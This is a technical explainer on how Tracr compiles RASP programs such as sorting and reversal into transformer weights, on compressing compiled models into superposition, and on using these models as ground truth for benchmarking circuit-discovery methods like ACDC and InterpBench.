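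With $\beta = 1$, the marker scores 100, the same as a match, so the head always attends to the marker as well. Tracr uses this setting for counting.

$\tilde W_{QK}$ has one row for each possible query value and one column for each possible key value, so both variables must be categorical. Tracr does not compile a select on a numerical variable. In the sorting program, an MLP layer therefore has to write the count as a one-hot code before the second head can use it. The values a head averages may be numerical or categorical, but Lindner and colleagues allow categorical values only if the head never attends to more than one token.

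### Counting and sorting on [30, 10, 20]

Tracr has its own version of `selector_width`, which uses the marker and needs only one head and one MLP. The head attends to all the matches and to the marker, with equal weight. As its value, it reads the entry that is 1 at the marker and 0 everywhere else. With $w$ matches, the head spreads its attention over $w + 1$ positions and outputs

$$x = \frac{1}{1+w}$$

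The MLP recovers $w = 1/x - 1$ with the buckets described above and writes it as a category.

In the sorting program, the first head has the following scores. Each row is a query, and the middle columns are the keys.

| Query | Marker | 30 | 10 | 20 | Output of the head | `target_pos` |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 | ⅓ | 2 |
| 10 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 20 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 | ½ | 1 |

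For the second head, $\tilde W_{QK}$ has three rows, for the positions 0 to 2, and four columns, for the `target_pos` values 0 to 3. It has a 1 wherever the position equals `target_pos`, so the column for 3 contains only zeros. The head's value is `tokens`.

| Query | Marker | 30 (key 2) | 10 (key 0) | 20 (key 1) | Token copied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position 0 | 50 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 10 |
| Position 1 | 50 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 20 |
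| Position 2 | 50 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 30 |

The MLP must also remove what the counting step writes at the marker's own position. The marker is not a number, so no key matches when it is the query. The head therefore attends only to the marker and outputs 1, which the MLP would convert to a count of 0. If that 0 stayed in the residual stream, the marker would have the same key as the 10. At position 0, the second head would then give the 10 a score of 100 and the marker a score of 150 (100 for the match plus 50 for being the marker), and the smallest token would be missing from the output. Tracr prevents this with an extra hidden unit that is active only at the marker and subtracts what the head and the MLP wrote there.

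The program fails on duplicates. On [20, 10, 10], `target_pos` is (2, 0, 0). Both 10s match position 0 and nothing matches position 1, so the output is 10, a blank and 20. Weiss and colleagues break ties with an `or` of two selectors, which Tracr does not accept. The library by DeepMind instead adds a small amount to each key in proportion to its index:

$$\text{key}_i = x_i + m\,\frac{i}{N}$$

Here $N$ is the maximum length and $m$ is a number the programmer supplies. With $N = 5$ and $m = 1$, the tokens [2, 4, 1, 2] get the keys 2, 4.2, 1.4 and 2.6. The counts are (1, 3, 0, 2), and the result is [1, 2, 2, 4].

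The library describes $m$ as the smallest key value, but what matters is the gap between different keys. If the keys are 11 and 10, in that order, and $m$ is 10, the formula turns them into 11 and 12, and the program leaves them in the wrong order. Choosing an $m$ no larger than the smallest gap is safe. (The formula in the paper's appendix adds the whole index instead of a fraction of it. On [2, 4, 1, 2] that would give the 4 and the second 2 the same key.)

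This change also adds dependencies. In the version without duplicates, the first head compares raw tokens, and only the key of the second head comes from an MLP layer. In the version with duplicates, each key combines a token with its index, so an MLP layer has to compute it. The first head then uses the result as both query and key. The two programs give the same output for every list without duplicates, but a correct explanation of one compiled model would be wrong for the other.

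### Steps 4 to 6: layers, residual stream and weight matrices

In step 4, Tracr arranges the blocks in layers. Each block has to come after everything it depends on, so Tracr measures the longest path from the inputs to each node and then merges levels where it can. Lindner and colleagues say that this method orders the blocks correctly but sometimes uses more layers than necessary. Sorting takes two layers. Layer 1 contains the first head and the MLP that inverts its fraction. Layer 2 contains the second head and, because every layer consists of attention and an MLP, an MLP that does nothing.

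In step 5, Tracr gives every variable its own dimensions in the residual stream. For a vocabulary of three tokens and a maximum length of 3, the sorting model needs the following dimensions.

| Contents | Dimensions | Written by |
|---|---|---|
| `tokens`, including the marker | 4 | Embedding |
| `indices` | 3 | Embedding |
| The constant 1 | 1 | Embedding |
| Fraction from the counting head | 1 | Attention, layer 1 |
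| `target_pos` | 4 | MLP, layer 1 |
| `sort` | 3 | Attention, layer 2 |

That makes 16 dimensions, and the published code adds one more for a token that pads short inputs. With a vocabulary of $V$ tokens and a maximum length of $n$, the total without padding is $2V + 2n + 4$, or 304 for 100 tokens and a length of 50. Every variable keeps its dimensions in the stream to the end, even the fraction from the first head, which nothing uses after the first MLP.

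This layout makes a compiled model far easier to read than a trained one, because a person can find `target_pos` by looking up four labelled dimensions. Lindner and colleagues point out that an interpretability tool could exploit the labels, and they suggest hiding them by rotating the coordinates of the residual stream. Another option is to compress the stream so that variables have to share dimensions.

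Up to this point, Tracr uses an intermediate representation built with Craft, a small library for matrices with named dimensions. Step 6 converts the Craft model into ordinary weights. Tracr joins MLP blocks that run in parallel into one layer and does the same with attention heads. It then splits each $W_{QK}$ into $W_Q$ and $W_K$ and each $W_{OV}$ into $W_V$ and $W_O$. The result runs on a standard transformer implementation in Haiku, a Python library for neural networks, except that Tracr omits layer normalisation, which most transformers use to rescale the vector at each position before a layer reads it. Rescaling would alter numerical variables, because their values are stored as magnitudes.

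### Where compilation goes wrong

Tracr lists the values of each variable separately and does not record which combinations can occur. In reversal, a position's index is always smaller than the length, so with up to 8 tokens the query `length - indices - 1` takes only the values 0 to 7. Tracr combines every length from 0 to 8 with every index from 0 to 7 and gets the values −8 to 7. The query therefore takes up 16 dimensions when 8 would be enough, and the subtraction needs 9 × 8 = 72 hidden units. Half of the columns or rows in the later lookup table are for values that never occur.

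Omitting a possible value from a variable's list is worse than including an impossible one. Lindner and colleagues say their method always lists every value a variable can take. For an average of zeros and ones, however, the published code lists only 0 and the fractions 1, ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on. It omits ⅔, the share of "x" tokens in "xxa". If a later MLP converts that share into a category, it has no bucket for ⅔ and treats it as one of the neighbouring values. A head that used the category as a query could then attend to the wrong position. `selector_width` avoids the problem because its fractions always have 1 as the numerator.

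Idle layers appear whenever a program's operations do not alternate between attention and MLP. The reversal program would fit in two layers if one MLP computed both the length and the subtraction. In Tracr, an MLP inside `selector_width` writes the length, and the subtraction needs a second MLP because it uses the first one's output. An idle attention layer sits between the two MLPs, and the final head comes after the second, so the compiled model has at least three layers. This is inefficient but harmless for testing, since anyone who knows the program also knows that the idle layers do nothing and that a tool is wrong if it finds an important component in one of them.

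Encoding errors are harder to predict because only some of them produce a message. Variables are categorical unless the programmer marks them as numerical. Tracr rejects a select on numerical variables, an aggregate whose input and output have different encodings, and an average of numbers other than 0 and 1. It also rejects a function of two numerical variables unless the function is a weighted sum.

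Other errors produce no warning. If a head averages a categorical variable over positions with different values, it mixes their one-hot codes, and the model gives a wrong answer. Tracr includes a function that checks for this, but it runs the program on an example input, so it can find the mistake only if that input triggers it. Negative numbers can also be lost when an MLP converts a category to a number, because the published code puts the table of results in $W_1$, before the ReLU, which turns every negative result into 0.

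A causal mask, which hides later tokens from each position, can change what a program computes. Tracr leaves it out by default but can add it. With the mask, the first head in the sorting model counts only the smaller tokens that came earlier, so on [30, 10, 20] `target_pos` becomes (0, 0, 1). Position 0 then copies the 30. Position 1 needs a key of 1 and position 2 needs a key of 2, but neither can attend to a position with the key it needs, so the output is 30 followed by two blanks. Rewriting the program would not help as long as the output has to occupy the same positions as the input, because the first output depends on later tokens, which the mask hides from the first position.

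DeepMind's library therefore separates programs that work only without a mask from those that work either way. Length, reversal, letter counts and sorting belong to the first group. The running fraction of "x" tokens belongs to the second because it doesn't depend on later tokens.

### Changing the key and predicting the attention

The following code compiles the sorting program with one extra line, which replaces each count $w$ by $2 - w$:

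```
from tracr.rasp import rasp
from tracr.compiler import compiling

smaller = rasp.Select(rasp.tokens, rasp.tokens, rasp.Comparison.LT)
target_pos = rasp.SelectorWidth(smaller)
changed = rasp.Map(lambda w: 2 - w, target_pos)
sel_sort = rasp.Select(changed, rasp.indices, rasp.Comparison.EQ)
sort = rasp.Aggregate(sel_sort, rasp.tokens)

model = compiling.compile_rasp_to_model(
    sort, vocab={10, 20, 30}, max_seq_len=3, compiler_bos="BOS")
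out = model.apply(["BOS", 30, 10, 20])
```

According to DeepMind's instructions for the compiler, `out.decoded` contains the answer and `out.attn_logits` contains the attention scores before the softmax. The program is enough to predict both. The first head should behave as before, because it runs before the change. The keys of the last head should change from (2, 0, 1) to (0, 2, 1), which swaps the positions of the 30 and the 10.

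A second change tests the default. If the extra line is `rasp.Map(lambda w: 3 if w == 0 else w, target_pos)`, the 10 gets a key of 3, and no position has a query of 3.

| Change | Keys of 30, 10, 20 | Position 0 attends to | Position 1 attends to | Position 2 attends to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2, 0, 1 | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| $2 - w$ | 0, 2, 1 | 30 | 20 | 10 |
| 0 becomes 3 | 2, 3, 1 | Marker | 20 | 30 |

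In the last case, the scores are more reliable than the decoded answer, because the head writes three zeros at position 0 and a decoder that picks the largest entry may still print a token there.

The extra line gives the model another MLP, so these networks differ slightly from the original. A stricter test keeps the original weights and overwrites the four `target_pos` entries in the residual stream after the first MLP. The predictions for the second head are the same. If the experimenter also holds that head's attention pattern fixed, the output should stay at [10, 20, 30] whatever the entries contain, because the head reads `target_pos` only as a key and takes its values from `tokens`.

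Overwriting the entries also makes it possible to change a key by degrees. Suppose the 10 keeps its key of 0, but the entry that marks it has the size $s$ instead of 1. At position 0, the 10 then has a score of $100s$ against the marker's 50, and its share of the attention is very nearly

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-100(s - 0.5)}}$$

At $s = 0.6$ the 10 still gets more than 99.99 per cent of the attention, and at $s = 0.4$ it gets less than 0.01 per cent. The curve is almost flat near the normal value of 1, with a slope of about $2 \times 10^{-20}$. An interpretability method that measured the importance of `target_pos` by the effect of a very small change would therefore give a score near zero, even though replacing the value changes which position the head attends to.

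## Compressing a compiled model and seeing what survives

Tracr's compiled models reserve separate dimensions for every variable, whereas trained models store information more compactly and probably use the same dimensions for several purposes. Lindner and colleagues compressed two compiled models to see whether this could make the models more like trained ones while preserving the known program.

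A feature is a single thing that a network represents. In a compiled model, each entry of a one-hot variable is a feature, and so is each numerical variable. Superposition means storing more features than there are dimensions, in overlapping directions.

Suppose features A and B share one dimension, where A writes +1 and B writes −1. A later layer detects A by reading the value and B by reading its negative. If only A is present, the layer reads 1 for A and −1 for B. The −1 is harmless in an attention score, because a matching key scores higher than a key with a negative score, just as it does with a key that scores 0. If both features are present, they cancel and the layer detects neither. Superposition therefore suits features that rarely occur together. The entries of a one-hot variable are never active together, so compiled models contain many candidates for superposition.

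### One matrix for the whole stream

Let $D$ be the number of dimensions in the compiled model and $d$ the smaller number after compression. A single matrix $W$, with $D$ rows and $d$ columns, translates between the two. If $z$ is the compressed stream at one position and $F$ is an attention or MLP layer, each step becomes

$$z \leftarrow z + F(zW^T)\,W$$

Each layer expands the stream to its original size, performs its original computation, and compresses the result before adding it to the stream. For an attention layer, $F$ also takes the other positions as input, expanded in the same way. Lindner and colleagues froze all of Tracr's weights and trained only $W$, which every layer shares.

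A vector $v$ that one layer writes reaches later layers as $vWW^T$. The $D \times D$ matrix $WW^T$ therefore records what happens to each named feature. A diagonal entry near 1 means that the feature keeps its full size, and an entry near 0 means that the compression has dropped it. The other entries measure how much of one feature later layers read as another. Since the rank of $WW^T$ is at most $d$, some loss or overlap is unavoidable. (The paper writes this matrix as $W^TW$, but with the stated shape of $W$ that product would be only $d \times d$.)

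Training minimises the average over inputs of two terms:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{out}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{layer}}, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{layer}} = \sum_i \left(h_i(x) - \hat h_{W,i}(x)\right)^2$$

The first term compares the final outputs of the two models, using cross-entropy for categorical outputs and squared error for numerical ones. The second term compares the output $h_i$ of each layer in the compiled model with its counterpart $\hat h_{W,i}$ in the compressed one. Without the second term, $W$ could produce the right outputs through any computation the frozen layers allow. Lindner and colleagues weighted the terms equally and report that other weightings gave similar results.

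Training a separate matrix for each layer, or letting the layer weights change, might have produced a more realistic model, but it would also have meant that the model could depart further from the program during training.

### The running fraction in fewer dimensions

The first program compressed was `frac_prevs`, which computes the running fraction of "x" tokens. The compiled model has 14 dimensions. Twelve hold the input, including the tokens and positions, and the other two hold `is_x` and the answer. Compressing the model to about 6 dimensions left performance essentially unchanged, but performance declined below that.

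Knowing the program makes it possible to interpret the learned matrix. At $d = 8$, the compression had discarded the entries for the tokens "a", "b" and "c", which the program never uses. The features it does use (the entry for "x", `is_x` and the answer) mostly had their own dimensions. The entries for the positions overlapped, as expected for sparse features that never occur together. When Lindner and colleagues reduced the same model to 8 dimensions with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the data vary most, it did not separate useful from useless features in this way.

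The entry for "x" and `is_x` also shared part of their space. They carry the same information, although `is_x` is empty until the first MLP layer writes it. Compression can thus make an input harder to distinguish from a variable computed from it, and a tool that searched for `is_x` by its direction might find the raw token instead.

No attention head in this program depends on an MLP layer's output. The program's success shows that a head can still compare raw positions when their codes overlap, but it is not evidence of what compression does to a key that an MLP layer has computed.

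### Sorting keeps its answers and changes a key

The second case, the sorting program for lists without duplicates, does have such a key, `target_pos`, which is each token's place in the sorted list.

The compressed model sorted with nearly perfect accuracy. Lindner and colleagues then compared the outputs of its layers with those of the compiled model by cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles. The average stayed around 0.8. An average cannot locate the difference, since four layer outputs could reach 0.8 with small deviations in all of them or with three perfect matches and a fourth at 0.2. Inspecting the outputs, however, led Lindner and colleagues to a single variable, `target_pos`. The compiled model stores it as a one-hot vector, while the compressed model appeared to use one dimension, which suggests a numerical code. (The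 sentence that reports this in the paper says "compiled" where it must mean "compressed".)

| Token in [30, 10, 20] | One-hot `target_pos` | Numerical `target_pos` |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | (0, 0, 1, 0) | 2 |
| 10 | (1, 0, 0, 0) | 0 |
| 20 | (0, 1, 0, 0) | 1 |

The variable that changed carries the MLP-to-attention dependency. The second head may well still get its key from the first MLP layer, but the key no longer has the form the compiler's labels describe. A researcher who overwrote the four labelled entries and saw no clean effect could wrongly conclude that the dependency was gone.

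A test that does not rely on the labels would be to insert the MLP layer's whole output from a run on [10, 20, 30] into a run on [30, 10, 20]. The tokens 30, 10 and 20 would then have the keys 0, 1 and 2, however the model encodes them. If the second head takes its keys from the MLP layer, the output should change from [10, 20, 30] to [30, 10, 20].

### How a number can serve as an address

*The Transformer Cookbook* (2025), a collection of hand-built transformer components, lists several alternatives to one-hot codes for pointing a head at a position. One-hot codes for $N$ positions need a width proportional to $N$. Nearly orthogonal vectors need a width that grows only with the logarithm of $N$, and a method that uses each position's number and its square needs a constant width.

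The construction for reversing a sequence without an MLP layer relied on the last method. If the query holds the wanted position $p$ and the key at position $t$ holds $t$ and $t^2$, the score

$$2pt - t^2 = p^2 - (p-t)^2$$

is highest at $t = p$. This is an illustration of the principle, not something Lindner and colleagues found in the weights of their compressed model.

Applying it to sorting requires some care, because there `target_pos` is the key and the position is the query. The head at position $t$ compares tokens with different values of $p$, so the term that matters is $p^2$. A term in $t^2$ adds the same amount to every token's score and has no effect on the softmax. On [30, 10, 20], the scores are:

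| Query | Score | 30 ($p=2$) | 10 ($p=0$) | 20 ($p=1$) | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position 0 | $2pt - p^2$ | −4 | 0 | −1 | 10 |
| Position 1 | $2pt - p^2$ | 0 | 0 | 1 | 20 |
| Position 2 | $2pt - p^2$ | 4 | 0 | 3 | 30 |
| Position 1 | $2pt - t^2$ | 3 | −1 | 1 | 30 (wrong) |

The last row fails because plain numerical keys lie on a straight line, where a key in the middle can't get the highest attention score. So a single number is not quite enough to sort three tokens. Unless a later step repairs the output, the near-perfect accuracy suggests that the second head had information besides the number.

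Even with Tracr's frozen lookup table, a slight bend in the line would supply it. Suppose that $W$ stores the four possible values of `target_pos` as unit vectors in two dimensions, at angles of 0°, 30°, 60° and 90°, and keeps everything else intact. A token with the value $p$ then gets the score

$$100\cos\big(30^\circ\,(p-t)\big)$$

at position $t$. A match scores 100 and its nearest neighbour 86.6, which is enough for the match to take almost all the attention. Four features fit into two dimensions, and the lookup still works. On a shallower arc the code would look even more like a single number, though the scores would be closer together.

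A model with this code would give the same output as the program on every list without duplicates, but not on [20, 10, 10], where the compiled model leaves position 1 blank. With the bent code, the keys 2, 0 and 0 all score 86.6 at that position, and the marker scores 50. The head averages over the three keys, so 10 gets two thirds of the weight, and a decoder that picks the largest entry prints the correct sorted list, [10, 10, 20].

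The extra information could also come from the first head, whose output $1/(1+p)$ is still in the stream. A head that favours low values of $p + 3/(1+p)$, which equals 3, 2.5 and 3 for $p = 0$, 1 and 2, would select the middle token. In that case, overlap in $W$ would have created a direct connection from the first head to the second that the program does not contain. Replacing each of the two sources separately and measuring the second head's scores would distinguish these possibilities.

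### What two programs can establish

The sorting result shows that a compressed model can lose the program's variables even with frozen layers, correct answers and a penalty on every layer's output. Lindner and colleagues accept that the compiler's annotations are then no longer exact ground truth, but they suggest that such discrepancies might reveal which codes networks naturally use.

It is unclear how often this happens, because they report low similarity for "some models" but examine only sorting in detail. The two cases also don't show that keys are more likely to change than values. The MLP layer in `frac_prevs` writes a single number, so there was no one-hot code to shrink, while the one in sorting writes a one-hot variable with an entry for every possible count. The different outcomes could be due to the variable's size, its role in attention, or both. Testing a program in which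 an MLP layer writes a large one-hot variable that a head uses only as a value would help separate these explanations.

The experiments also give little evidence about what training from scratch would find, because only $W$ was learned by gradient descent and the layers around it kept the structure that Tracr had built. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) point out in *InterpBench* that components that are entirely zero stay zero under this compression.

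### Later attempts

Lindner and colleagues left the code for learning $W$ out of the published compiler, so repeating the experiment means rebuilding it. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues rebuilt it in *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) for reversal and sorting, with five possible tokens and a maximum length of 5. They added a ReLU after the expansion, which removes negative interference such as the −1 in the example of features A and B. They also weighted the layer term 100 times as heavily as the output term.

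Their measure of superposition does not require a known program. They trained a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites each activation vector as a combination of a few directions from a larger set. If direction $i$ accounts for a share $p_i$ of the total activation, the number of effective features is

$$F = e^{-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i}$$

$F$ is 10 when ten directions are used equally, and smaller when they are used unequally. Superposition, as they define it, begins when $F$ exceeds the number of dimensions.

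The models settled at about 12 effective features for reversal, which takes 45 dimensions when compiled, and 10 for sorting. Compression removed spare dimensions until there was about one per effective feature. Beyond that point, the effective feature count $F$ fell with the number of dimensions, and the models eventually failed. Transformers that Bereska and colleagues trained from scratch on the same tasks converged to the same feature counts.

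This seems to conflict with the overlapping position codes in `frac_prevs`. Bereska and colleagues suggest that features in algorithmic tasks are active too constantly for superposition to work, whereas Lindner and colleagues attribute the overlap to the sparsity of the position entries. The two studies used different programs and counted features differently. Lindner and colleagues examined features named by the program, while Bereska and colleagues used an entropy measure, which gives little weight to a feature that is rarely active. Bereska and colleagues call their findings preliminary. They counted features without identifying them, and only after the final layer, so their results don't show whether `target_pos` became a number again.

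*Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers* (2024), which trains one model to translate another's weights into RASP, suggests testing decompilation on compressed models as a possible step towards decompiling trained transformers, because gradient descent has shaped some of the compressed models' matrices. Given the sorting result, however, a decompiler that returned a compressed model's original program might be describing the source code rather than the model's computation.

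Another way to get less artificial models is to train new weights and enforce the program during training. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* does this with six RASP programs that check whether a list of ten numbers is a permutation of 1 to 10, producing 100 variants of each. It compares the variants' internal representations by how well a linear map can turn each into the other. This is a better test than cosine similarity for a change of encoding, because it ignores a rotation of the residual stream but still detects a loss of dimensions. For example, a linear map can turn the one-hot codes for 0, 1 and 2 into those numbers, but no linear map can turn the numbers back into one-hot codes.

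## Testing interpretability tools on known dependencies

Many interpretability tools search for a circuit, the part of a network that carries out a particular task. Researchers have mostly judged these tools against circuits worked out by hand, which can be wrong or incomplete. Gupta and colleagues found an example in GPT-2 small, an early language model, on a task where the model must name the person who receives something. When they replaced the output of the first MLP layer, the model missed the right answer 99.9 per cent of the time. The researchers who found the circuit used as the reference in earlier tests had not studied this layer and left it out, so a tool that correctly reported the layer would score lower on those tests.

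With a compiled model, the program itself supplies the key.

### Writing the key for reversal

The compiled reversal program has three layers with one head each. Head 1 and MLP 1 compute the length, MLP 2 computes `length - indices - 1`, and head 3 uses the result as its query. Head 2 and MLP 3 are idle.

To score a tool, we can draw the model as a graph of components, with separate inputs for each head's query, key and value. An edge runs from one component to another if the second uses something the first wrote. Tracing the program gives 12 edges.

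| Edge | What it carries |
|---|---|
| Embedding → head 1, query | Tokens (every pair matches) |
| Embedding → head 1, key | Tokens and the marker |
| Embedding → head 1, value | The marker |
| Head 1 → MLP 1 | The fraction 1/(1 + length) |
| Embedding → MLP 1 | The marker, for cleaning up its position |
| MLP 1 → MLP 2 | `length` |
| Embedding → MLP 2 | `indices` |
| MLP 2 → head 3, query | `length - indices - 1` |
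| Embedding → head 3, query | The constant 1, for the marker's score |
| Embedding → head 3, key | `indices` and the marker |
| Embedding → head 3, value | Tokens |
| Head 3 → output | The reversed sequence |

Every component could in principle read from the embedding and from everything before it, which makes 46 possible edges. The other 34 are false.

The next step is to run the tool and count the true edges it missed and the false edges it reported. Suppose a tool gets everything right except that it connects MLP 2 to head 3's value instead of its query. It has found 11 of the 12 true edges (92 per cent) and reported 1 of the 34 false ones (3 per cent). Both rates look good even though the tool is wrong about the model's only MLP-to-attention dependency. Edges from an MLP layer to a head therefore need a separate score. The model has nine possible edges of this kind, one of which is true,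 and this tool missed the true one and reported a false one.

### Confirming the dependency with a swap

An experimenter can confirm the edge by running the model on an input and a donor, then inserting MLP 2's output from the donor run into the input run. If the input is "hey" and the donor is "abcd", MLP 2 writes the queries (2, 1, 0) on the input and (3, 2, 1) at the first three positions of the donor.

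| Position in "hey" | Query before | Copies before | Query after | Copies after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | y | 3 | Nothing (attends to the marker) |
| 1 | 1 | e | 2 | y |
| 2 | 0 | h | 1 | e |

Head 3's attention pattern changes as the program predicts, but the result depends on the choice of donor. MLP 2 writes (2, 1, 0) on both "abc" and "hey", so a swap between these two inputs changes nothing even though the dependency is real.

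Swapping the output at every position also does not distinguish queries from keys. In the other version of reversal, MLP 2 computes the keys and the queries are the raw indices. The same swap then gives the same new attention pattern, because $k = n-1-i$ and $i = n-1-k$ are the same condition. Swapping at a single position does distinguish them, because a changed query alters one row of the attention pattern and a changed key alters one column. If only position 1 receives the donor's value, MLP 2's output there changes from 1 to 2. In the query version, position 1 now copies the y, and the other two positions behave as before. In the key version, no key matches position 1's query, so position 1 attends to the marker, while position 2 divides its attention between the h and the e.

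### Why final outputs are not enough

An experimenter who looks only at a model's final output may be unable to tell whether the MLP layer computed a query or a value. For example, two small models can both output a 1 at every "x" and a 0 elsewhere. In model A, the MLP layer writes an address, which is 0 at an "x" and, at any other token, a code that matches no position. The head uses this address as its query. At an "x", it copies a constant 1 from position 0, and elsewhere it attends to the marker and copies nothing. In model B, the MLP layer writes the 1s and 0s, and each position attends to itself and copies its own number.

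| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| MLP output on "xax" | 0, no match, 0 | 1, 0, 1 |
| Head attends to | Position 0, marker, position 0 | Positions 0, 1, 2 |
| Final output | 1, 0, 1 | 1, 0, 1 |
| Final output with the MLP output from "axx" | 0, 1, 1 | 0, 1, 1 |
| Head attends to after the swap | Marker, position 0, position 0 | Positions 0, 1, 2 |

The two models give the same final output for every input and every donor, even if the swap affects only one position. No amount of this data would show that the MLP layer supplies a query in model A and a value in model B, but the attention patterns show it immediately.

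Another way to tell the models apart is to change what the head's query reads while its key and value still read the original MLP output. Only model A's final output then changes. A tool that treats the query, key and value as separate entry points can distinguish the models from final outputs alone, but a test that treats the head as a single unit cannot.

### ACDC and the edges that do not change

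*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) used two Tracr models to test the algorithm ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery). One model computes the running fraction of "x" tokens and the other reverses a list. ACDC starts at the output and works backwards. At each component, it takes the incoming edges one at a time and replaces the value each edge carries with the value it would carry on a different, "corrupted" input. If this changes the model's output by less than a chosen threshold, ACDC permanently deletes the edge. The remaining edges form the circuit.

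Conmy and colleagues compared ACDC with adapted versions of two older methods. Subnetwork Probing (SP) uses gradient descent to find which components it can switch off, and Head Importance Score for Pruning (HISP) ranks components by a gradient-based estimate of their importance. They scored each method over its whole range of settings by plotting the share of true edges it found against the share of false edges it reported, then measuring the area under the curve, which is 1 for a perfect method.

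| Model | ACDC | SP | HISP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running fraction | 0.679 | 0.525 | 0.679 |
| Reversal | 0.200 | 0.193 | 0.577 |

(The main text of the paper puts ACDC ahead of both other methods on reversal, which these figures from its appendix contradict.)

ACDC's score of 0.200 does not mean that it did worse than guessing, because Conmy and colleagues draw the curve pessimistically. Where a method's settings leave a gap, they draw the curve as if the method found no more true edges until the next measured point. A method that finds a fifth of the true edges and no false ones, then no more true edges until it returns the whole model, scores exactly 0.2.

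When Conmy and colleagues replaced activations with zeros instead of values from a corrupted input, ACDC recovered both circuits perfectly at every threshold. Corrupted inputs probably gave lower scores because most of reversal's edges carry the same activations on every list of a given length. If the corrupted inputs were other lists of the same length, then by the table above only two of the 12 edges would affect the output, the one from the tokens to head 3's value and the one from head 3 to the output. That would give a score of about 0.17. Counted the same way, the running fraction program has five edges. Three depend on the tokens and the other two carry positions into the head's query and key, which would give a score of 0.6. Both estimates are close to the published scores, although Conmy and colleagues may have divided the models up slightly differently.

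If this explanation is right, the corrupted inputs hid the MLP-to-query edge in reversal but revealed the MLP-to-value edge in the running fraction. Edges into queries or keys are not always harder to detect. In the sorting program, an MLP layer computes a key that depends on the tokens, so a different list of the same length would usually change the key.

Using zeros solves the problem for Tracr models because a zero in these models means a variable is blank. In a trained network, a component may never output zero, so setting its output to zero may cause effects unrelated to the task. Conmy and colleagues mention this kind of argument but prefer corrupted inputs because more interpretability projects have used them.

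Later tools have also done well on compiled models. *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (2024) reports that its method, which learns which edges to remove, perfectly recovers the same two circuits. *Sparse Autoencoders Enable Scalable and Reliable Circuit Identification in Language Models* (2024) reports a perfect score of 1.0 on reversal, the running fraction, sorting, and sorting by frequency. Its answer key lists the query, key and value vectors that belong to the circuit. A correct answer could therefore show that head 3's query matters in the reversal model, but not that the query comes from an MLP layer.

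None of these three papers gives a separate score for edges from an MLP layer to a query or key. Since Conmy and colleagues' graph has separate queries, keys and values, ACDC's perfect recovery of the reversal circuit must include the edge from MLP 2 to head 3's query, but this is evidence about only one edge in one program.

### More programs to test on

In *TracrBench*, Thurnherr and Scheurer (2024) set out to provide more compiled models. Writing RASP by hand is slow, so they asked language models to do it. GPT-4 produced correct programs for 49 of their 121 tasks, and they wrote the other 72 themselves. Most of the programs contain 3 to 10 RASP operations, but the longest has 43. The largest compiled model has 2.7 million parameters.

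Each program had to pass five checks:

1. It runs without errors.
2. It gives the right output on 1,000 test inputs of up to 10 tokens.
3. Tracr's own validator accepts it.
4. It compiles to weights.
5. The compiled transformer gives the right output on the same 1,000 inputs.

The last check is important because, as the averaged one-hot codes showed, a correct program can compile to a model that gives wrong answers.

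The paper's scores measure how well language models write RASP. GPT-4 Turbo, for example, solved 57 of 101 test tasks with up to five attempts at each, but wrote correct Python for 96 per cent of them. None of the scores measures an interpretability tool, so the benchmark doesn't score how well a tool finds edges from an MLP layer to a query or key.

Many of its programs have no MLP-to-attention edges. Gupta and colleagues trained models on 59 of the programs. Judging by their descriptions, about two thirds of these apply a function to each element separately, such as cubing it or checking whether it is prime, which requires no attention. Others are more promising, such as one that copies the first half of a sequence onto the second half in mirror image. A researcher who wanted to test a tool on MLP-to-attention dependencies would first have to trace the queries and keys in each program and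 select the suitable programs.

### Training ordinary weights to follow a program

InterpBench, a benchmark by Gupta and colleagues, contains 86 models. They derived 85 from Tracr programs, including the 59 in TracrBench, and trained the other on a simplified version of the GPT-2 circuit mentioned above. For each Tracr program, they trained a new transformer from data, using the compiled model as a teacher.

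The new transformer has the same number of layers as the compiled one but up to four heads in each, so that some heads have no role in the program. Gupta and colleagues pair each head and MLP layer that the program uses with a component in the same layer of the new model. The training method, Strict Interchange Intervention Training (SIIT), then repeats three steps on pairs of inputs, here called the base and the donor:

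1. Choose a component that the program uses, and replace its output on the base input with its output on the donor. Do this in both models, and adjust the new model's weights so that its answer moves closer to the compiled model's.
2. Choose a component of the new model that has no partner in the program, and replace its output in the same way. Adjust the weights so that the new model still gives the right answer for the base input.
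3. Run the new model on the base input without any replacement, and adjust the weights towards the right answer.

If the base is "hey", the donor is "abcd" and the component is MLP 2, the first step would train the new model to output a blank, y and e. This step therefore teaches the model what should happen in a swap as well as the task.

The second step is the "strict" part, which Gupta and colleagues added to an existing method. Without it, the paired components can pass every swap test while unpaired components do some of the computation. When they trained models without this step, several components outside the circuit had large effects on the output. For the 69 models they added after the main evaluation, they made the step stricter by replacing a random subset of the unpaired components, half of them on average, instead of one at a time. This prevents one unpaired component from taking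 over from another.

Swap tests support the answer key well in the 16 models of the main evaluation. When Gupta and colleagues swapped each component outside the circuit, none changed more than 9 per cent of the outputs, and most changed none. Other interventions had larger effects. In a model that computes the balance of opening and closing brackets, half of the components outside the circuit each changed at least 75 per cent of the outputs when set to zero. In the running-fraction model, replacing all the outside components at once with their average values left no answer within 0.05 of the correct one.

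Gupta and colleagues accept that the circuits may not be entirely true, but note that zeroing is widely regarded as unreliable. The benchmark's answer key is therefore most trustworthy for tools that swap activations between inputs. A tool that uses zeros may be marked wrong for reporting a component that has a real effect under zeroing.

### How the tools rank

Gupta and colleagues ran five methods on the 16 models. Besides ACDC, they tested two forms of SP, one that switches off components and one that switches off edges. They also tested Edge Attribution Patching (EAP), which uses gradients to estimate the importance of all edges at once, and a version of EAP with integrated gradients, which smooths these estimates.

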